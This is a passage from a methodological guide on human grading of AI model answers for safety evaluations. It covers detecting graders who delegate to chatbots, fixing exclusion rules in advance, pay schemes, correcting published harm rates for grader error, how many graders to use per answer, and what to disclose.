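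Software that detects machine-written text works best on answers a model wrote from scratch. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took three surveys that people had answered before 2020 and used language models to produce AI versions of the responses. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so a detector that guesses at random would score 0.5.

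The best detectors scored up to 0.93 when a model had written the answers from the questions alone, but only up to 0.74 when a model had polished a person's answer. When an agent imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, the best detector for each setting averaged 0.61.

Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.75 by looking at all of a respondent's written answers together. Their agents answered more of the optional questions than people did, kept closer to the question, and wrote answers of more even length, with fewer very short ones. The improvement is useful but not enough to identify individuals. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the method caught 27.7% of the AI responses. In a team of 90 people and 10 agents, it would flag about three agents and four or five people.

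The method also needs several pieces of writing from each person. Its score fell to 0.655 when the researchers removed half of the text questions. Graders who explain one grade in ten would soon write more than most survey respondents, so detection might work better on them, but their explanations would be shorter and more alike.

Specific written reasons used to be good evidence that a grader had read the answer and sincerely disagreed. A chatbot can now write reasons that refer to a particular sentence near the end of the answer, so a written reason needs to be backed up by a typing record or a short conversation with the grader.

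### What a pass now proves

A grader who follows written instructions, passes obvious attention checks and gets easy reference items right now shows only that a person or a language model read the text. These checks are still worth using, because a grader who fails them probably didn't read the text properly or delegate the task to a model properly. Consistent grades on repeated items don't show that a person did the grading either, since a model can be very consistent.

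Video checks, visual puzzles and browser checks can still separate many people from agents. Typing records can separate people who write their own reasons from people who paste them. But none of these methods reliably detects a person who clicks a grade that a chatbot suggested, so the organiser has to look for the chatbot's influence in the grades. Here are two ways to do that, neither of which the studies above tested.

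The first uses reference items that models get wrong. The organiser runs several popular chatbots on candidate items and keeps those where experts agree with each other but at least one chatbot gives the opposite grade. On 20 items that one chatbot gets wrong, a careful grader who is right 90% of the time will miss about two, while a grader who copies that chatbot will miss nearly all of them. The items shouldn't require specialist knowledge, or Chloe will fail them too. The organiser will also need to replace items whenever a new model gets them right, and a grader may be using a chatbot that the organiser didn't try.

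The second compares supervised graders with remote ones. The organiser has some graders work in a supervised room without access to a chatbot, assigns items at random to them and to the remote graders, and measures how often each group agrees with the judge model. Careless clicking lowers this agreement, but delegating to a model similar to the judge raises it. In the earlier example, the judge would match 78% of the supervised grades and 87% of the remote ones. With 500 grades from each group, that gap would be almost four standard errors. Until the organiser has explained such a gap, they should use only the supervised grades to validate the judge.

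## What should follow when a grader fails, and can the final figure be corrected?

When a grader fails a check, the organiser has to decide what to do about the grader and the grades already recorded. Some graders need feedback, some need different items, and a few need to be removed. The remaining grades will still contain errors, which can make a rare harm look several times as common as it is. The organiser can correct the final figure for this distortion only if they know the graders' error rates very precisely.

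### Matching the response to the cause

The organiser should examine the check before blaming the grader. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* explains that people often fail a check that looks like the many questions around it, because they skip text that seems unnecessary. A hidden reference item also looks like the items around it, but it is fairer because nobody can grade an answer properly without reading it.

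If the check is sound, the right response depends on why the grader failed.

| Cause | What to do about the grader | Which past grades to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't read the answers | Warn her, remove any incentive to rush, and exclude her if she carries on | Everything since she last did well on the checks |
| Ben's threshold is too high | Give feedback on borderline examples | His passes on borderline answers |
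| Chloe doesn't know chemistry | Give her other subjects | Her grades on chemistry |
| Dev found the rubric unclear | Rewrite the rule | Every grader's grades under that rule |
| Eva disagrees with the policy | Ask her to apply it and record her objection separately | Those where she applied her own view |

Retraining a grader doesn't correct the grades they have already entered. Grader C, whose threshold is too high like Ben's, passed 895 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, and 40 of those were harmful. Someone else has to recheck the passes, starting with the most doubtful. Excluding Dev would be a mistake, because the next careful reader would have the same trouble with the wording.

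The organiser can also keep a weak grader but give that grader's grades less weight. If graders make independent mistakes and are equally likely to err in either direction, the best weight in a vote is ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the grader's accuracy. A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Suppose two 60% graders pass an answer and a 90% grader flags it. A simple majority vote would pass the answer, but the weighted vote would flag it. If half of all answers are harmful, the weighted vote is right in 80% of such cases.

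Weighting doesn't help when Ana was the only person to grade an answer. Neither weighting nor Dawid and Skene's method can account for gaps in knowledge such as Chloe's.

### Fixing the exclusion rule in advance

Suppose a developer will release a model only if graders flag fewer than 5% of its answers. Ten graders judge 100 answers each and flag 52 in total, or 5.2%. One grader, who flagged 11, worked unusually fast, and another, who flagged two, missed an attention check.

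| Exclusion rule | Graders kept | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude nobody | 10 | 5.2% |
| Exclude anyone who missed a check | 9 | 5.6% |
| Exclude anyone who worked too fast | 9 | 4.6% |
| Exclude anyone who did either | 8 | 4.9% |

All four rules are defensible, but two of them allow the release. A developer who sees these figures before choosing a rule can pick a convenient one, perhaps without noticing the bias. The organiser should write the rule down before anyone sees the results, including exactly how fast is too fast. If an unforeseen problem turns up, someone who can't see the results should decide what to do, and the organiser should publish the figure with and without the resulting change.

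An exclusion rule can be a bad one even if it is set early. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots offer useful help that users haven't asked for, using GPT-5.4 to score the answers. To check its scores against human judgement, the researchers had people on Prolific grade 60 answers with the same rubrics. Before collecting any data, they registered a rule to exclude anyone who had graded at least five items and whose weighted kappa with the judge model was below 0.10. The rule removed one of the 18 people who submitted grades.

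This is circular, because the researchers used the judge to choose the people whose grades would test it. Even if people's grades had no relation to the judge's, roughly a third of people grading 17 items each would have a kappa above 0.10 by chance. Only those people would remain, and their average kappa would be about 0.25.

The circularity made little difference here. The remaining people matched the judge on 148 of 258 grades (57%). Even if the excluded person had disagreed with the judge on all 17 items, including those grades would have lowered the figure only to 54%. With more exclusions, the effect could be large. The researchers also collected a written reason and a completion time for each grade, and an exclusion rule based on those would have avoided the circularity.

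### Withholding pay

Harfi and colleagues paid the excluded grader in full. This is usually right, because poor grades are often weak evidence of bad faith, even though they are a good reason to leave data out.

Prolific lets researchers reject work after one failed attention check in a study of under five minutes, or after several in a longer one. They can also reject clearly low-effort work, such as a few words or gibberish in place of a paragraph. When software flags a response as inauthentic, Prolific tells researchers to consider the person's explanation and ask its support team if they are unsure.

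These rules don't fit long grading jobs well, because a careful grader who fails 2% of checks has a 26% chance of failing two or more out of 50. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* lists hidden instructions and nonsensical questions as the permitted attention checks. A hidden reference item is neither, so a wrong grade on one seems a poor reason to refuse payment on Prolific.

A rejected worker loses the payment and, as Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig explain in *Should I Reject This Participant?*, also gets a lower approval rating. Harfi and colleagues accepted only people with a rating of at least 95% and 100 previous submissions, so someone with exactly 100 submissions would lose access to such jobs at the sixth rejection. CloudResearch's Connect platform lets researchers pay for work they reject, which some ethics boards require. *Rationale and Study Checklist for Ethical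 Rejection of Participants* proposes agreed steps that would protect workers from unfair rejections and let researchers reject poor work with confidence.

Sometimes the organiser has caused the failure, for example by paying per item. Suppose graders earn 20 cents per item and need two minutes to grade a 400-word answer carefully. A careful grader earns $6 an hour, and a skimmer who spends 12 seconds on each answer earns $60. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to skim, but the organiser has to estimate the hours realistically. Harfi and colleagues paid £17 for 17 items, which they expected to take an hour. At the median of 241 seconds per grade, the items would take 68 minutes, so the hourly rate was closer to £15.

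Liu and colleagues name exhaustion as one common reason for poor grades, and distress could have a similar effect. A grader who has spent the morning on answers about suicide and child abuse might start skimming to avoid the details, and their grades would then look like Ana's. If failures cluster on disturbing subjects or late in a shift, shorter sessions and the right to skip items are better responses than a warning.

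### A bonus for passing, or pay for each correct grade

Organisers often pay a bonus to graders who reach a pass mark. Liu and colleagues compared this with pay that rises in proportion to the score, using a mathematical model:

1. The company announces how pay will depend on n checked items.
2. The grader chooses η, the share of items to read properly, by weighing the likely pay against the effort.
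3. The company receives the value of the grades minus the pay.

The loss is how much worse off the company is than if it could see η directly and pay for it.

If graders earn a bonus for passing, those well above the pass mark can put in less effort, so the company has to set the mark high enough that good graders sometimes fail. People who dislike risk want higher average pay in return for this uncertainty, which raises the company's costs.

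With proportional pay, each correct grade earns the same amount whatever the score, so there is no mark to aim for. Pay still varies with luck, but the variation averages out quickly as n grows. The results are:

loss with a bonus ∝ 1 / √(n log n)

loss with proportional pay ∝ 1 / n

| Checked items | Loss with a bonus | Loss with proportional pay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 42% | 25% |
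| 400 | 18% | 6% |

Each column shows the loss as a percentage of its own value at 25 items, so the table doesn't show which scheme has the smaller loss at 25 items. Liu and colleagues also proved that no payment scheme can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n.

The kind of item matters as well as the number. Both formulas multiply n by the information each item gives about effort, c² / (1 − c²η²), where c again measures how clear-cut the items are. For a grader who reads 90% of items (η = 0.9), a clear-cut item (c = 0.9) gives about 24 times as much information as an ambiguous one (c = 0.3).

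These are proofs about a model, and nobody has tested them on paid graders. The model assumes that:

- graders dislike risk, know the payment rule and choose the effort that suits them best
- each further improvement takes at least as much effort as the last and is worth no more to the company
- pay has a minimum and a maximum
- the results on different checked items are independent
- the ideal level of effort is neither zero nor the maximum.

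The conclusions change if some of these assumptions fail. If graders don't mind risk, proportional pay has no loss, even with one checked item. If they can choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, the loss with a bonus shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/n.

Still, proportional pay seems worth trying. Instead of a $20 bonus for getting 45 of 50 reference items right, an organiser could pay 80 cents for each correct grade after the 25th, since a guesser would get about 25 right. An error in the answer key would then cost a grader 80 cents instead of possibly the whole bonus. The payment should depend on reference items split evenly between harmful and acceptable answers. If it depended on matching grades for repeated items, a grader who always pressed "safe" would earn the maximum.

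### Correcting the published rate

Suppose that a share π of a model's answers is harmful, and that graders have a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of FA. The share they flag overall is

observed rate = π × H + (1 − π) × FA

Subtracting FA from both sides leaves π × (H − FA) on the right, so

true rate = (observed rate − FA) / (H − FA)

The formula gives the true rate, 10%, for both graders B and C, who flagged 45.5% and 10.5% of the same answers. The calculation is (45.5 − 40) / (95 − 40) for B and (10.5 − 5) / (60 − 5) for C.

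When harm is rare, small mistakes in the error rates the organiser uses can make the corrected figure very inaccurate. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 3%. Among 1,000 answers, graders correctly flag nine harmful ones and wrongly flag about 30 acceptable ones, so they report that 3.9% of answers are harmful.

| Assumed hit rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected rate of harm |
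|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 3% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 80% | 3% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 4% | Below zero |
| 99% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

A ten-point error in the hit rate barely changes the corrected figure, but a one-point error in the false-alarm rate doubles it or gives an impossible value, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and nearly all the flags are false alarms.

A typical reference set is too small to measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough to correct the final figure. If a grader with a true false-alarm rate of 3% judges 25 acceptable reference items, there is a 47% chance that they flag none, which would give a corrected rate of 4.3%, and a 36% chance that they flag one, which would give a corrected rate below zero. To estimate the corrected rate to within half a percentage point, the organiser would need about 5,800 grades of acceptable reference items,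 even if the hit rate were known perfectly.

More reference items won't help if they are too easy. In the last row of the table, graders do almost perfectly on the reference items but worse on real answers, and the correction removes hardly any of the false alarms. The method in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* selects highly certain items, so error rates measured on them will be too low for ordinary answers. A set full of alarming but acceptable items, like the answer about poisoning a tree stump, would make the false-alarm rate look too high. The error rates should come from a random sample of real answers that experts have also graded.

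For rare harms, it is usually cheaper to have experts regrade every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 39 answers and confirm nine. Dividing nine by the 90% hit rate gives ten harmful answers in 1,000, or 1%. An organiser who mistakenly used a hit rate of 75% would get 1.2%, a much smaller error than those in the table.

Experts should also check a random sample of the passes, in case the graders miss far more than the organiser thinks. If the hit rate is 90%, nine confirmed flags would mean one missed harmful answer among the 961 passes, and a sample of 200 would probably not include it. If the hit rate is 30%, the same nine flags would mean about 21 missed answers, and the sample would include about four of them.

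Comparing two models is easier than measuring one. Suppose an older model gives harmful answers 3% of the time and a newer one 1%, and the same graders flag 5.6% of the older model's answers and 3.9% of the newer one's. The false alarms nearly cancel when the organiser subtracts one rate from the other, and dividing the difference by H − FA gives the true improvement of two points. Using a false-alarm rate of 2% or 4% instead of 3% changes this result by less than 0.05 points. Without the correction, the flagged rate falls by only about a third, while the true rate of harmful answers falls by two thirds. The method fails if the graders change their threshold between the two models.

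### More graders for each answer, or more answers?

With a fixed budget, an organiser can have many answers graded once or fewer answers graded several times. Grading more answers reduces the effect of chance but not the false-alarm rate, so the graders in the example would still report 3.9% after grading a million answers. Having several people grade each answer can reduce false alarms, because one person's mistake is outvoted unless a colleague makes it too.

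| Method, for 1,000 answers of which 10 are harmful | Grades needed | Answers counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One grader for each answer | 1,000 | 39 |
| Majority of three graders | 3,000 | 12 |
| One grader, then two more for each flagged answer, with a majority vote | 1,077 | 11 |

The third method takes only slightly more grading than the first and is more accurate than either alternative. The extra graders shouldn't know that anyone has flagged the answers, so the organiser should mix in some answers that passed, which adds a few grades. These figures assume that graders make mistakes independently, but an answer that alarms one careful person may well alarm the other two, so the real counts would fall less.

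Researchers have also studied this choice for tests of judge models and other automatic classifiers. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated two models that label items, one of which labelled them just as people would, while the other's labels included some random noise. They looked for the smallest number of human grades that would reliably show which model was better. With simulated data based on DICES, the answer depended on how they scored the models:

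- When they compared each model's label with the majority human grade, they needed 1,000 grades, and one grader for each conversation worked best.
- When they compared the full spread of labels, so that a 60–40 split counted differently from 90–10, they needed only 500 grades, with 80 people for each conversation.

Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, saying that three to five graders per item are often too few to capture the range of opinion and that more than ten are often necessary. For matching a majority, they too recommend more items. Even when the goal is to capture the range of opinion, 500 grades at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations, far too few to represent fraud, self-harm, privacy and the other topics a safety policy covers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested their recommendations by collecting new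 grades.

Other results also depend on what the researchers measured. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often repeated studies rank systems in the same order, and found that grading twice as many documents once each was consistently better than grading each document twice. It compared only one grade per document with two, so it provides little evidence about the effect of collecting 100.

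All these calculations can be too optimistic if they treat every grade as independent. One harsh grader who judges 200 answers affects all 200. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the analysis keeping track of who gave each grade. For social media comments that the same people had graded in batches of 20, the number of grades needed to compare models by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, when the difference between the models was smaller, even 50,000 grades weren't enough for that comparison. An organiser should therefore spread the work over more people, whether or not each answer gets more grades.

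For counting rule-breaking answers, the evidence favours grading more answers, with extra graders for any that someone flags. A project that records opinions needs at least ten graders per answer and enough answers to cover each kind of harm.

### What to disclose

Readers can't judge a published rate of harm without knowing how the organiser produced it. A report of human grading should include:

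- **The task:** the full rubric, what graders could see and whether they knew which model had written each answer.
- **The graders:** how the organiser recruited and trained them, what they earned, how long they took, and whether they could use AI.
- **The checks:** the number and type, the pass mark and who set the correct grades.
- **Exclusions:** the rule, the date when the organiser fixed it, how many people it removed, and the main result with and without them.
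- **Agreement:** the name of the statistic, its value before any discussion, and how many answers graders flagged.
- **Error rates:** the hit rate and false-alarm rate, with their uncertainty and a description of the items behind them.
- **The result:** the uncorrected rate beside any corrected one.

Harfi and colleagues report much of this. For example, they state that only 45 of their 60 answers received the three grades needed for a majority vote, so readers know the comparison between the majority and the judge covers only those 45.

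Organisers should also publish the individual grades, including those from excluded graders, with an anonymous code for each grader. Public datasets often omit these codes, and without them nobody else can tell whether one harsh grader produced most of the flags. If a corrected rate comes out below zero, organisers should publish the negative number, because rounding it up to zero would hide the failed correction and make the model look perfectly safe.
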